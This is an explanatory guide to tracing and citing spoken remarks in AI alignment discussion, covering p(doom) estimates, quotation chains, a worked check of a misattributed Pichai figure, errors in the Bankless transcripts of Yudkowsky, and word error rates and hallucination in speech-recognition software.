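# Citing spoken remarks in AI alignment writing: transcripts, clips, paraphrases and quotation chains

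## From speech to citation: the steps and the terms

AI alignment is the study of how to get artificial intelligence systems to do what people intend. Its researchers publish papers, but they also often explain their views on podcasts, in interviews and in talks, and much of what other writers cite as their views comes from these spoken remarks. A remark reaches print through a transcript, a short video clip or someone's summary, and often through several of these in a row. Each step can change the wording or the meaning, and sometimes the person to whom the remark is attributed. Anyone citing such a remark, or checking someone else's citation of it, has to trace it back through those steps toward the recording.

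### Why the field leans on speech

A paper on alignment usually defends a single result. It rarely says how likely its author thinks a catastrophe is, or which colleague the author considers badly wrong, but an interviewer with three hours will ask about both. On Doom Debates, a show about AI risk, the host asks guests for their probability of catastrophe in a regular segment. Members of LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, post such conversations as articles in their own right. LessWrong's *Transcripts* page includes several episodes of AXRP, an interview show for alignment researchers, and the full text of an appearance on the podcast Bankless by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the field's best-known pessimists. The page also includes a Twitter exchange and a Facebook thread, so the word "transcript"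 in a title doesn't prove that the remarks were spoken.

One listener's index gives an idea of how much recorded talk there is. *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask* (Bardoonii, 2026), an April post on the EA Forum (the discussion site of the effective altruism movement), describes a search tool that covers 392 podcast episodes and 1,259 hours of talk. Listening to all of it at forty hours a week would take more than seven months. A companion post on LessWrong, *What's actually inside 1,259 hours of AI safety podcasts?*, lists eight sources, including AXRP, 80,000 Hours and the interview shows of Dwarkesh Patel and Lex Fridman, and counts 75,534 searchable moments, about one per minute. Bardoonii built the tool because they kept losing track of where people had made particular arguments.

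The index still has large gaps. In a follow-up, *I indexed 1,259 hours of AI safety podcasts*, the developer reported eight appearances by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, and only three by Yudkowsky. The Bankless interview and all of Doom Debates were missing. Being able to search the text also doesn't establish who said what. Bardoonii's post credits Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, with an estimate of about 10 per cent, but according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), that figure came from Fridman, who was interviewing him.

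### P(doom)

P(doom), for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Its first use was presumably in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left on LessWrong in May 2009. Tyler was a sceptic, and he had the end of the world in general in mind: he wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and pointed to the probability of 0.5 that the astronomer Martin Rees had mentioned in *Our Final Century*. The term began, as Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes it, as an inside joke among rationalists, the community around LessWrong. It became prominent in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and senior scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public about AI. Nobody fixed its meaning along the way. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, noted that Fridman apparently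 meant the chance that AI ever kills everyone, at any point in the indefinite future, and that many people used the term for nuclear war and climate change as well. Others count only disasters that happen by 2040 or so, or count a dystopia as doom even if people survive in it, as the reference site AISafety.info explains in *What is "p(doom)"?*

A speaker who gives a p(doom) of "20 per cent" is expressing their own uncertainty, much as a fan might give a team one chance in five against opponents it has never met. They are not reporting how often such things happen. In September 2026, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views and brought p(doom) to the general public. People outside the field tend to understand the number differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that inside a laboratory, 10 per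 cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane or a drug.

A *conditional estimate* is the probability of an event if something else happens first, such as the building of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Suppose a guest gives superintelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving this century, and a 40 per cent chance of bringing catastrophe if it arrives. The conditional estimate is 40 per cent, but the overall chance of catastrophe by this route is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* objected to a proposed conditional question because one person would quote the answer to the question as stated, and someone else would take it for a forecast of what will happen on the current path.

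Speakers also differ in whether they adjust their estimates for other people's opinions. An *independent impression* is what a person believes from their own reasoning alone, and an *all-things-considered estimate* is what they believe after that adjustment. In 2024, Hinton gave an independent impression of more than 50 per cent and an all-things-considered estimate of 10 to 20 per cent. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes the first figure.

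### From the question to the citation

A remark can pass through nine steps on its way into someone's argument, and something can go missing at each.

1. The question. An interviewer's wording sets the event, the period and the conditions that the answer is about, and a quotation without the question loses all of them.
2. The answer. The speaker replies at once, so the qualifications that an hour's thought would have supplied may never exist at all.
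3. The recording. The *primary recording* is the fullest surviving audio or video of the occasion, and it lacks whatever the producers cut and, if it is audio only, whatever the speaker pointed at.
4. The transcript. An *automatic transcript* is text that speech-recognition software produces from a recording, with little or no human correction; tone disappears, and individual words or the identity of the speaker may go too.
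5. The edited or copied transcript. An *edited transcript* is one that a person has changed for accuracy, readability or length, and a qualification can go out with the false starts, while a copy on another site may miss repairs that the original publisher made later.
6. The clip. A *clip* is a short extract of a recording that circulates without the rest, so the viewer loses the minutes on either side.
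7. The news report. A journalist quotes a few words and gives the remainder as *paraphrase*, a report of what someone said in the reporter's own words, at the cost of the speaker's choice of terms.
8. The reference table. A compiler enters a name and a number, perhaps with a date, and drops the sentence that contained the number.
9. The citation. A writer cites the table, the report or the clip, and the reader loses the way back to the recording.

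Few remarks go through all nine steps, and the order varies. A table may link straight to a video, and a news report may draw on a table. In the news article *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), the section on the odds links its estimates to a YouTube video, a post on X, a post on LinkedIn and a CNN transcript. It also links to a p(doom) table maintained by PauseAI, a group campaigning for a halt to AI development. PauseAI links each percentage in the table to a source and warns that speakers often leave out the time horizon. Such links may take a reader to a recording of the speaker or to another article. A *quotation chain* is a series of texts in which each takes a statement from the one before rather than from the recording.

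A transcript's *word error rate* is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Every word counts equally, so leaving a "not" out of an hour's talk of 9,000 words adds only about a hundredth of a percentage point to the rate, even though it reverses the meaning of a claim. *Speaker labelling*, which engineers call diarization when software does it, is the separate task of deciding who said which words. A transcript with every word right can still attribute the host's opinion to the guest.

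### How unrevised speech differs from prose

A podcast guest can't delete a bad sentence as a writer can, only add another. Suppose a guest says, "I'd put it at thirty, well, thirty if nobody slows down, so overall maybe fifteen." Everyone in the room understands that the answer is fifteen. But "I'd put it at thirty" is a complete sentence, and someone who reads only those words can't tell that the speaker took them back a second later. Because writers remove such first attempts in revision, readers are used to assuming that an author stands behind each printed sentence, but they should be slower to assume this of speech.

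What a speaker says also depends on the question. When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom), she answered that she was an optimist. She said it was more like 15 per cent only after the interviewer asked whether that meant zero. Without the follow-up, the record would describe her as an optimist and include no number. AISafety.info, which tells the story, also points out that people's figures fluctuate with whatever they are thinking about, even when they have learned nothing new. A guest who has just spent an hour discussing engineered viruses might well give a different number after an hour on progress in alignment. Writers' moods vary too, but they can usually reread their words later, before publishing.

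Speakers adjust what they say to their audience. In one of the September 2026 posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he heard the same people express fear. Coxon is one former employee describing colleagues he does not name, so readers can't use his claim to discount any particular interview. It is still a reason to record where a remark was made and to whom, since the same person may talk differently to a television anchor than to a specialist host.

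Print also has no standard way to show tone. A laugh, a long pause or a rising pitch can signal to listeners that a number is partly a joke or a guess. Hedges put into words are easier to preserve, but whoever quotes the number has to include them. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", and Scribner printed the remark directly under Hinton's range. Copying only the range into a table makes it look firmer than Hinton said it was.

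### What a citation of speech can claim

A writer who cites an interview for the sentence "Researcher A thinks that X" may be claiming as many as four things: that A said certain words, that the words meant X, that A still holds the view, and that X is true. Writers seldom specify which of these they mean, and each needs its own evidence.

The primary recording is the best evidence of a speaker's exact words, and a careful transcript is the next best. Seeing a quotation in many places adds little evidence, because fifty articles that copied it from one another all rely on the same original source.

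Meaning is harder to establish. An exact quotation can mislead if it leaves out a condition in the question, while a paraphrase can be fair without using any of the speaker's words. The evidence for meaning is the question, what was said in the minutes around the answer, any definition the speaker gave, and what the speaker has written on the subject elsewhere. Such writing can be very good evidence. The blogger Scott Alexander published Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* after someone had misinterpreted his beliefs, so that he could refer people to one list. Before giving a date for artificial general intelligence, he defined it as AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, which few people manage to do in the middle of a conversation.

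A recording from 2023 can't show whether the speaker still holds the view. That takes a recent statement, or at least a search for one. The most useful find is a *correction*, a later statement in which the speaker asks people to take the words, their meaning or the belief behind them differently. Writers can avoid much of the difficulty by using the past tense, since "A said in 2023" needs only the old recording, while "A thinks" is a claim about the present. If Coxon is right about how his colleagues talk to the press, some of them may not have fully meant what they said even at the time.

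Establishing whether X is true requires other evidence. If A said on a podcast that a certain training method fails, experiments determine whether it does, and the interview adds only A's authority. There is no such experiment for p(doom), and Scribner states that no scientific method can determine the odds. Cosmos Institute contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could redo Graunt's calculation, but a stated p(doom) has no such records behind it. Even a perfect quotation is therefore evidence only of what one person, who may be very well informed, believed at the time.

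## Finding the original recording and the exact passage

A writer needs to confirm that a speaker expressed a view before asking whether the speaker still holds it or whether it is true. Citations of printed sources often fail this check, even when the source is an article the writer could have reread in ten minutes. Tracing a spoken remark takes longer, but most of the work is routine.

### How often written citations are wrong

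Medical researchers have been checking one another's references since the 1980s. They use "quotation" for any claim that an author attributes to a source, with or without quotation marks. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4 per cent of quotations contained an error and 11.9 per cent contained a major one, which usually means that the claim seriously misrepresents the source. In one early study, an example of a major error was a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome that cited sources that never mentioned the condition. Writing "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients counted as a minor error.

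A decade later, Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, extended the search to October 2023 and pooled 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations. Two reviewers extracted the data independently. The overall error rate was 16.9 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0), and the rate of major errors was 8.0 per cent (6.4 to 10.0). At that rate, an article with forty quotations would contain about three that badly misrepresent their sources.

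The error rate fell from 25.4 to 16.9 per cent because the calculation changed, not because authors became more careful. Many studies reported how many references they had checked but not how many separate claims relied on them. For the update, Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing numbers of claims from studies that did report them, which enlarged the denominator and lowered the rate. When they recalculated the original 28 studies in the same way, they got 17.0 per cent, and they found no improvement over time. Results varied so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5 to 46 per cent. Journals with a higher impact factor had somewhat fewer errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so quotations in respected journals still need checking.

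All these figures concern written sources in medicine, so they shouldn't be quoted as an error rate for podcasts. Still, writers are probably no more careful with speech, because it is harder to check. An article's text can be searched, but checking a three-hour conversation may require listening to it.

The update also covers authors who cite a review article for a finding that first appeared elsewhere. Many researchers count this as an error in itself, partly because such secondhand quotations are often wrong. This practice is the written version of a quotation chain. Suppose, for illustration, that each retelling of a remark had an independent 8 per cent chance of introducing a serious error. After three retellings, the chance of at least one such error would be 1 − 0.92³, or about 22 per cent, a risk that writers avoid by going back to the recording.

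### Working back to the recording

The first step is to identify the occasion by following the citation's links until one names a show, an event or a broadcast. "On a podcast" is too vague, because a speaker may have discussed the same subject on several. Pichai, for example, discussed the dangers of AI on Fridman's podcast in 2025 and on Hard Fork in March 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported his doubts about a proposed six-month pause in AI development. If the citation names no occasion, a search for the speaker's name with an unusual phrase from the remark may find it. A percentage is a poor search term because too many pages contain it.

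The next step is to find the fullest recording, which is normally on the site or channel of whoever made it. A show may publish a video, an audio version with advertisements and a set of clips, all with similar titles, so it helps to compare their lengths. A twelve-minute upload of what was evidently a long interview is an extract. Broadcasters also sometimes put a longer cut online than the one they aired.

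A reader can find the passage by searching a transcript and then going to that point in the recording. It helps to search for words from the question as well as the answer, and to try several spellings, since "p(doom)" may appear as "P doom", "p-doom" or "probability of doom". If the passage isn't at the time given in a citation, that time may come from a different version of the episode, and a chapter list can help the reader work out the time difference between the two versions.

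Once you've found the passage, it helps to start listening a minute or so before the question, because the interviewer may have defined the event or set a condition there. It also helps to keep listening until the conversation has clearly moved to another subject. Guests often come back to a number after the host reacts to it, and the second version may include an important qualification.

Writers should confirm who is speaking by voice, or by sight if there is video. Hosts also give opinions, often just before asking for the guest's, and transcription software sometimes attributes one person's words to the other.

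Researchers should record the date of the speech separately from the dates of the upload and of any report, because only the speech date shows when the speaker held the view. For example, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave a talk at Stanford University in April 2024, according to Benzinga, but the recording didn't appear on YouTube until August. A citation based on the upload date would be four months off.

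### Did Sundar Pichai say 10 per cent?

Bardoonii's EA Forum post credits Pichai with "~10%" without naming an episode. The index behind the post includes Fridman's show, though, and Pichai was the guest on episode 471. The Lex Fridman Podcast page for that episode lists a chapter called "P(doom)" at 50:11, while Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* starts the same chapter at 44:34. Both times are correct, because the transcript follows the video and the chapter list follows the audio version, which opens with several minutes of sponsor messages. Other chapters also differ by about five minutes and 37 seconds, so a reader can convert any time from one version to the other.

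At 44:34 Fridman introduces p(doom) as the probability that advanced AI "might destroy all of human civilization". He says, "I would say my p(doom) is about 10%", and asks Pichai for his. Pichai talks for about a minute and a half without giving a number. He says a large organisation can achieve almost anything if everyone in it works towards the same goal, but humanity as a whole is very hard to organise like that. If p(doom) were really high, though, he thinks people would at some point unite to lower it, and that the danger therefore partly regulates itself. Fridman praises the answer and brings up the chance of doom without AI. Pichai agrees that AI could help with hard problems, again without giving a number, and they take a break.

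The transcript therefore confirms Axios's attribution of the figure to Fridman. The online encyclopedia entry on p(doom) also lists the figure under Fridman's name, links to his sentence in the transcript and has no row for Pichai. El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper, reported that the interviewer had said 10 per cent and that Pichai had given no figure.

Fridman's number could have been attributed to Pichai in several ways. Bardoonii has said that the search tool takes some speakers' names from episode titles, and this episode's title begins with Pichai's name. A search result containing Fridman's sentence might therefore have appeared under Pichai's name. Video Highlight's *Sundar Pichai*, an apparently automatic summary of the episode, includes the words "estimates this risk at about 10%" without saying who made the estimate. Anyone reading those words under a heading with Pichai's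 name would naturally assume the estimate was his.

Pichai's actual words about the size of the risk are harder to establish, because the show's own transcript contains two versions of the key sentence. The video opens with a preview taken from the answer. In the transcript of the preview, Pichai is optimistic, "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". The transcript of the full answer omits "but that doesn't mean", so he says he thinks the underlying risk is pretty high. Read literally, the two versions contradict each other. According to the transcript page, a person produced the text and it may contain errors. Another transcript, *#471* (2026) on the site CEOInterviews.AI, includes "that doesn't mean" but leaves out his next remark, that he had a lot of faith in humanity to rise to the moment.

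He most likely started one sentence and dropped it for another: "but that doesn't mean... I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Without the break, he would be saying that his optimism doesn't mean he thinks the risk is high, which nobody needs to explain. And "but I have a lot of faith in humanity" follows naturally only if he has just admitted to a serious risk. If this reading is right, whoever transcribed the full answer left out the false start, and whoever transcribed the preview kept the words but didn't mark the pause. This is an inference from the text, so a writer who wants to quote the sentence should listen for a break after "mean".

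News reports gave readers no sign that the transcripts disagree. Axios quoted Pichai as saying "but ... the underlying risk is actually pretty high", with the ellipsis exactly where the transcripts differ. Okemwa's Windows Central article, *Google CEO claims the probability of AI causing existential doom*, credits Axios for the quotation. In its headline, Pichai calls the probability of doom "pretty high".

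That headline would be misleading even if Axios had understood the sentence correctly. By "underlying risk" Pichai apparently meant the danger before people respond to it, and he was optimistic because he expected them to respond. Applying "pretty high" to the final probability reverses his answer.

El Cronista went further, claiming in its headline that Pichai had confessed that AI will destroy civilisation, although its article was careful about the numbers. PPC Land (2025), a marketing news site, ran a milder headline about his "self-modulating" theory of safety. But its article expanded a few improvised sentences into a four-stage mechanism, supported by precedents such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which Pichai hadn't mentioned in his answer.

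The dates need the same care. PPC Land dates the episode's publication to 5 June 2025, but the conversation took place some time before that. At 14:03, Pichai mentions having watched Lionel Messi play in San Jose a couple of weeks earlier, so a fixture list would show roughly when he was speaking. *#471* includes a ready-made reference dated 6 July 2026, thirteen months after the episode came out. A writer who pasted it into a bibliography would make a 2025 remark appear to be from 2026.

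An accurate replacement for the EA Forum line would be that Fridman put his own p(doom) at about 10 per cent in an interview published in June 2025, and that Pichai gave no number when asked for his.

### Repeated remarks and missing recordings

Well-known speakers repeat themselves, so it is easy to find a genuine recording of the wrong occasion. Pichai told Fridman that he had called AI more profound than fire or electricity many years earlier, in what "might've been 2017 or 2018". But he also made the comparison in April 2023, when Prakash (2023) quoted him calling AI the most profound technology that humanity "is working on". When he recalled the earlier remark for Fridman, he said "will ever work on". Such differences in wording can show which occasion a quotation came from. Pichai's recollection can help locate the first occasion, but it can't replace a dated recording because he was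 unsure of the year.

Mixing up the occasions on which someone gave a probability can change the claim. In June 2025 Axios gave the p(doom) of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as 10 to 25 per cent. In September 2026 it wrote that he had told its reporters the previous year that the figure was 25 per cent. The encyclopedia entry lists the range beside a date in September 2025, three months after Axios printed it. Someone relying on that row would think Amodei gave a range that September, and might miss that he had also given the single figure of 25 per cent.

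A writer should cite the occasion on which the speaker used the quoted words, and shouldn't attach the date of one interview to the wording of another. Showing that someone has held a view for years takes at least two dated remarks. If several recordings match a vague paraphrase equally well, the writer should cite the one they checked and say that whoever wrote the paraphrase may have meant another.

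Sometimes it is clear where a remark was made, but the recording is no longer available. In his Stanford talk, Schmidt said that Google had decided work-life balance was "more important than winning". Royle (2024) reported that the video had more than 40,000 views within about a day. It then disappeared from YouTube at Schmidt's request, according to Shibu. A year later, Fortune (2025) still quoted the sentence, and reported that Stanford had deleted the video and that Schmidt had taken back the comments.

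When a video is no longer public, the first thing to try is its old address in a web archive. A writer can then search other video sites for the title, since viewers often repost recordings that have attracted attention, and check any copy for cuts. Transcripts made while the video was public are also useful, particularly if two people made them independently. The host or the speaker may still have the file and be willing to confirm a passage. If all of this fails, the writer should cite the earliest report by someone who appears to have watched the recording, and say that the recording is no longer public.

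Even without the video, there is good evidence that Schmidt made the remark, because he told the Wall Street Journal that he "misspoke" about Google's working hours, and people rarely apologise for things they didn't say. But his apology doesn't confirm the exact wording. Remarks that were never recorded are even weaker evidence.

### How much checking a citation deserves

Nobody can spend an hour on every citation, so a workable rule is to check a remark in proportion to how much of the argument would have to change if the citation were wrong. Surprising claims deserve extra effort. For example, a report that the head of Google gave civilisation a one-in-ten chance of destruction is surprising enough to justify opening the transcript.

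Three claims about the Fridman interview show how the rule works. A writer who mentions in passing that Pichai has discussed p(doom) in public only has to find the exchange in the show's transcript. To claim that he gave no number when asked, a writer has to read the whole exchange, including what follows his answer. If an argument depends on Pichai thinking the risk is "pretty high", the writer has to check the recording, because the transcripts differ on that sentence, and search for anything he has said on the subject since.

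Someone who compiles a table of estimates should hold every row to the strictest of these standards, since other people will copy the rows without checking them. Jergas and Baethge's remedies for quotation errors, as reported in *Journal Watch*, include spot checks by editors and reviewers and a declaration by authors that they have checked the material they cite. For a table of p(doom) figures, an editor might pick five rows at random and trace each to its recording. If even one has the wrong speaker, the compiler should trace all the others before publishing. A writer who runs out of time should cite the transcript or news report they used, so that readers don't assume anyone has listened to the recording.

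## Automatic transcripts and their errors

Many podcast transcripts begin as the output of speech-recognition software, and some are never edited. The software spells and punctuates wrong words as neatly as right ones, so readers often can't spot the errors from the text alone. Knowing how the software works helps readers find them, because it gets some kinds of word wrong much more often than others.

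### How software turns sound into text

A typical transcription system first cuts the recording into segments, often using a voice activity detector, a small program that identifies which stretches contain speech. Some services discard the rest, so any words the detector mistakes for silence are never transcribed. The software then converts each segment into a grid of numbers showing how much energy the sound has at each pitch at each moment. One neural network, the encoder, turns this grid into a more compact description, and another, the decoder, generates text from that.

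Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, writes a word or part of a word at a time, based on both the sound and the text so far. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained the model on 680,000 hours of audio. From this training, the model learned what words sound like and which words tend to follow which. This usually helps, since many phrases sound alike and can be told apart only by context. But when the sound is unclear, the model still produces a plausible continuation, which then influences the next choice, so one wrong word can lead to a wrong sentence.

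Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, describe hallucination as a failure of grounding, in which the audio no longer guides the transcript closely enough. They studied two speech recognisers of different designs and bypassed parts of each encoder in turn. Skipping a middle block had little effect, but skipping the last one made the output go wrong on nearly every utterance. The connection between sound and text therefore seems to depend heavily on that last block. They present this loss of grounding as a precondition for invented text and don't claim to have explained every case.

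The system also has to add punctuation, capital letters and digits. Speakers don't pronounce full stops, so it infers where sentences end, and a misplaced full stop can attach a phrase to the wrong claim.

A program usually labels speakers by dividing the recording where the voice seems to change, computing a numerical voice profile for each stretch, and grouping similar profiles as "Speaker 1", "Speaker 2" and so on. It matches the words to these groups by their times, and a person or another program supplies the names. A three-word interruption contains very little speech to profile, and a stretch where two people talk at once doesn't fit either group. Labels are therefore least reliable where host and guest interrupt each other, which is often where they disagree.

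### The Bankless transcripts

Bankless (2023) premiered its interview with Yudkowsky on YouTube on 20 February 2023. Two LessWrong users, Andrea Miotti and remember, posted a lightly edited transcript, and another user, vonk, transcribed a follow-up question-and-answer session. About two weeks after the premiere, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted corrected versions of both transcripts on the EA Forum. He also commented under the LessWrong transcript, listing some of the errors most likely to mislead.

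Several of the transcript's errors concerned who was speaking. When Adams began to ask why AI would hate people, Yudkowsky cut in with "It doesn't hate you", and Adams finished his question. The transcript attributed all of this to Adams, so he seemed to answer himself. Later, a host observed that nuclear weapons hadn't destroyed the world so far. Yudkowsky replied that AI was harder than nuclear weapons, then that it was a lot harder. The transcript attributed the first remark to the host and omitted the second.

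The transcript also left out "for seventy years" when Yudkowsky asked whether he would get to stick around that long if he were given godlike powers. It skipped several turns of an exchange about rockets, and it changed "far out of distribution", a technical phrase for conditions unlike those in a system's training, to the meaningless "far to distribution".

Readers also found "fish-and-chain" for "fission chain", which suggests that software wrote the first draft, and "Elon Muck" for Elon Musk. The transcript had "name" for "mean" in Yudkowsky's joke that he was within one standard deviation of "my own peculiar little mean", an error that is easy to miss because the result almost makes sense. One reader noticed that Yudkowsky had called the AI researcher François Chollet "Francis", so correcting the name would have made the transcript less faithful to the recording.

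The dispute over "crypto" was about meaning, since the software had transcribed the word correctly. Yudkowsky said that "people in crypto" were good at breaking things, and on a cryptocurrency show many listeners would take that to mean cryptocurrency. Bensinger changed it to "crypto[graphy]", pointing out that Yudkowsky clarified himself a few sentences later by saying "cryptographical systems", and that his tone in the video made this clearer. A commenter who had listened to the same passage still thought the first "crypto" meant cryptocurrency, and objected to putting an interpretation into a transcript. Bensinger's reading is probably right, since Yudkowsky had often made the same point about cryptography in writing. The square brackets at least show readers which letters Bensinger added.

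The question-and-answer session was harder to transcribe. Vonk spent more than eight hours correcting words the software had misrecognised. The recording had gaps, Yudkowsky sometimes spoke fast, and vonk wasn't a native speaker of English. Bensinger still found so many errors that he thought the transcript might leave careless readers with less accurate beliefs than they started with. In one place, the transcript had question marks in place of the name of a researcher Yudkowsky had praised. A commenter identified him as Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, but didn't know whether the name was audible. Bensinger's version includes the name without a note that someone may have supplied it from context.

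Miotti fixed the misspellings that readers reported, but both posters of the main transcript missed Bensinger's list at first. According to a note on the post, they updated the text to match his on "11/5/23". The errors stayed up for about eight months if that date is in American notation (5 November), or about two if the day comes first (11 May). Passages copied before the update may still be circulating with the old wording.

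### One wrong word in nineteen

In the formula for word error rate, wrong words are substitutions, missing words are deletions and added words are insertions:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A program counts these errors by lining up the transcript with a correct version in the way that needs the fewest changes. Extra words count as errors, so the error rate can exceed 100 per cent.

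A transcript with a low word error rate can still change a speaker's meaning, as one of Bensinger's corrections shows. Yudkowsky had been describing an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which he thought events had settled in his favour. "But Robin Hanson does not feel that way," he said, "and would probably be happy to expound on that at length." The LessWrong transcript put a full stop after "way" and continued, "I would probably be happy". Word error rate normally ignores punctuation, so the only error is "I" in place of "and". With Bensinger's 19 words as the correct version, the rate is (1 + 0 + 0) / 19, or 5.3 per cent. The error makes Yudkowsky, not Hanson, the person who would be happy to expound, and nothing in the sentence looks wrong.

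Other single-word errors in the same sentence would produce the same rate. The first row of the table shows the real error, and the other rows show hypothetical ones.

| Error | Type | Word error rate | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" for "and" | Substitution | 5.3% | Yudkowsky offers to expound |
| "not" missing | Deletion | 5.3% | Hanson agrees with Yudkowsky |
| "Hansen" for "Hanson" | Substitution | 5.3% | A search for the name misses the passage |
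| "um" added | Insertion | 5.3% | None |

A transcript with a higher word error rate can also do less damage. The transcript of Yudkowsky's ten-word question about sticking around for seventy years lost three words, a rate of 30 per cent, but kept most of the sense. In the exchange about whether AI hates people, the transcript had all 17 words right, a rate of zero, but attributed four of them to the wrong person. The rate was also zero for "crypto".

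### How accurate current systems are

Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, who work for a dictation company, tested eleven current transcription systems in October and November 2026 (*Beyond Word Error Rate*, 2026). One member of the team read 106 messages aloud. On the messages read in a quiet room, the systems had word error rates between 3.7 and 9.8 per cent, measured against the words spoken. At those rates, a transcript of an hour's talk of 9,000 words would have roughly 330 to 880 errors. Many would be harmless, since the test counted "seven" for "7" as a mistake.

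Recording conditions can make far more difference than that. The same systems had error rates of only 0.8 to 2.5 per cent on studio recordings of 107 people reading a well-known passage, though this test didn't count differences in number format and spelling. The rates were 38.7 to 94.9 per cent when a distant microphone recorded speech in a room where several other people were talking. A podcast with a good microphone for each guest should have error rates closer to those in the studio, although guests improvise and interrupt. The rates for a question from the back of a lecture hall may be closer to those in the crowded room.

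The software around the recogniser can also cause errors. When Mansoor and colleagues put a voice activity detector in front of Whisper and let it discard apparent silence, the error rate on whispered messages rose from 10.1 to 51.4 per cent. Two other systems cut off at least the last three words of 4 of the 16 whispered messages. Few podcast guests whisper, but many drop their voices at the end of a sentence, where speakers often put conditions. If the software cuts off the end of "thirty per cent, if nobody slows down", the remaining words still look like a complete estimate.

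An advertised error rate may also be measured against something other than the words spoken. The reader in this test departed from the script in 85 of the 106 messages, for example by repeating words or correcting themselves. Some services have a setting that removes these repetitions and corrections. When Mansoor and colleagues compared the output of Google's Gemini with the script, turning the setting on cut the error rate from 6.9 to 3.9 per cent. When they compared it with what the reader had said, the rate went from 3.7 to 4.6 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People dictating emails will usually want the tidier text, but someone citing an interview may lose the evidence that a speaker hesitated over a number or took it back.

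### Names, numbers, negation and speakers

Every system in the test got names right less often than other words. The worst got 81.4 per cent of names right and 91.1 per cent of other words, and only this gap was statistically clear. A transcript can get many names wrong and still have a low word error rate, because names are a small share of the words. In this test they were 183 of 10,776, so the gap added only about 0.2 percentage points to the worst system's word error rate.

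Errors in names, numbers and technical terms may be a bigger problem in conversations between specialists. *OSynth* (2026), a study of meeting transcripts, found that they made up about two thirds of one system's errors. In Mansoor and colleagues' test, names were only 3 to 5 per cent of the wrong words, probably because everyday messages contain less jargon. An interview about alignment is more like the meetings. In *OSynth*, giving the software a list of workplace terms helped it recover some that it had missed, but helped less with numbers. A podcast producer could likewise supply a list containing "Yudkowsky" and "out of distribution", but would still have to check the percentages.

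Researchers sometimes count the errors in important words separately. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) does this for sums of money, dividing the errors in amounts by the number of amounts spoken. The same method would suit p(doom). Suppose an hour's interview contains six probabilities and the software writes "fifty" where the guest said "fifteen". The error rate for probabilities is one in six, or about 17 per cent, but the mistake barely changes the error rate for the whole transcript. Writing "15" for "fifteen" is only a difference in formatting. Mansoor and colleagues found that one system wrote 68 per cent of the numbers that should have been in digits as words, although it had recognised them correctly.

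Negation errors need a separate count for the same reason. *Beyond WER* (2026), a study of software that takes notes during medical appointments, defines a negation error rate as the share of conversations in which the transcript reverses at least one relevant finding, such as "fever" for "no fever". In interviews, "can't" is one word to check, because in fast speech it can sound almost the same as "can".

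Mansoor and colleagues streamed recordings of one speaker at a time in their English tests, so their English error rates don't measure the accuracy of speaker labels. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) proposes measuring it indirectly, by comparing an error rate that counts wrong labels with one that ignores them. According to the paper, people often spot a wrong label easily, but a program can't reliably identify one from the transcript alone. Readers usually notice a wrong label because the conversation doesn't make sense, as when a host appears to answer his own question. If the host and guest hold similar views, the conversation may still make sense with a label swapped.

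### Invented text

Speech-recognition software sometimes writes words that correspond to nothing in the recording, an error researchers call hallucination. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large outside study of this error in Whisper. It used interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented passages tended to change between runs, so the researchers looked for segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, then checked those segments by hand.

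Koenecke and colleagues confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4 per cent. In one, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper got most of this right but added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and on the second run it added one about egg wash. In other segments it added made-up names, violence or thanks to viewers for watching. The researchers judged 38 per cent of the inventions to be harmful. Their method would have missed any invented text that was the same in both runs, so the true rate may have been higher. But the measured rate comes from a 2023 service and an unusual group of speakers. Inventions were more common for people whose speech had long pauses, and most podcast guests pause less.

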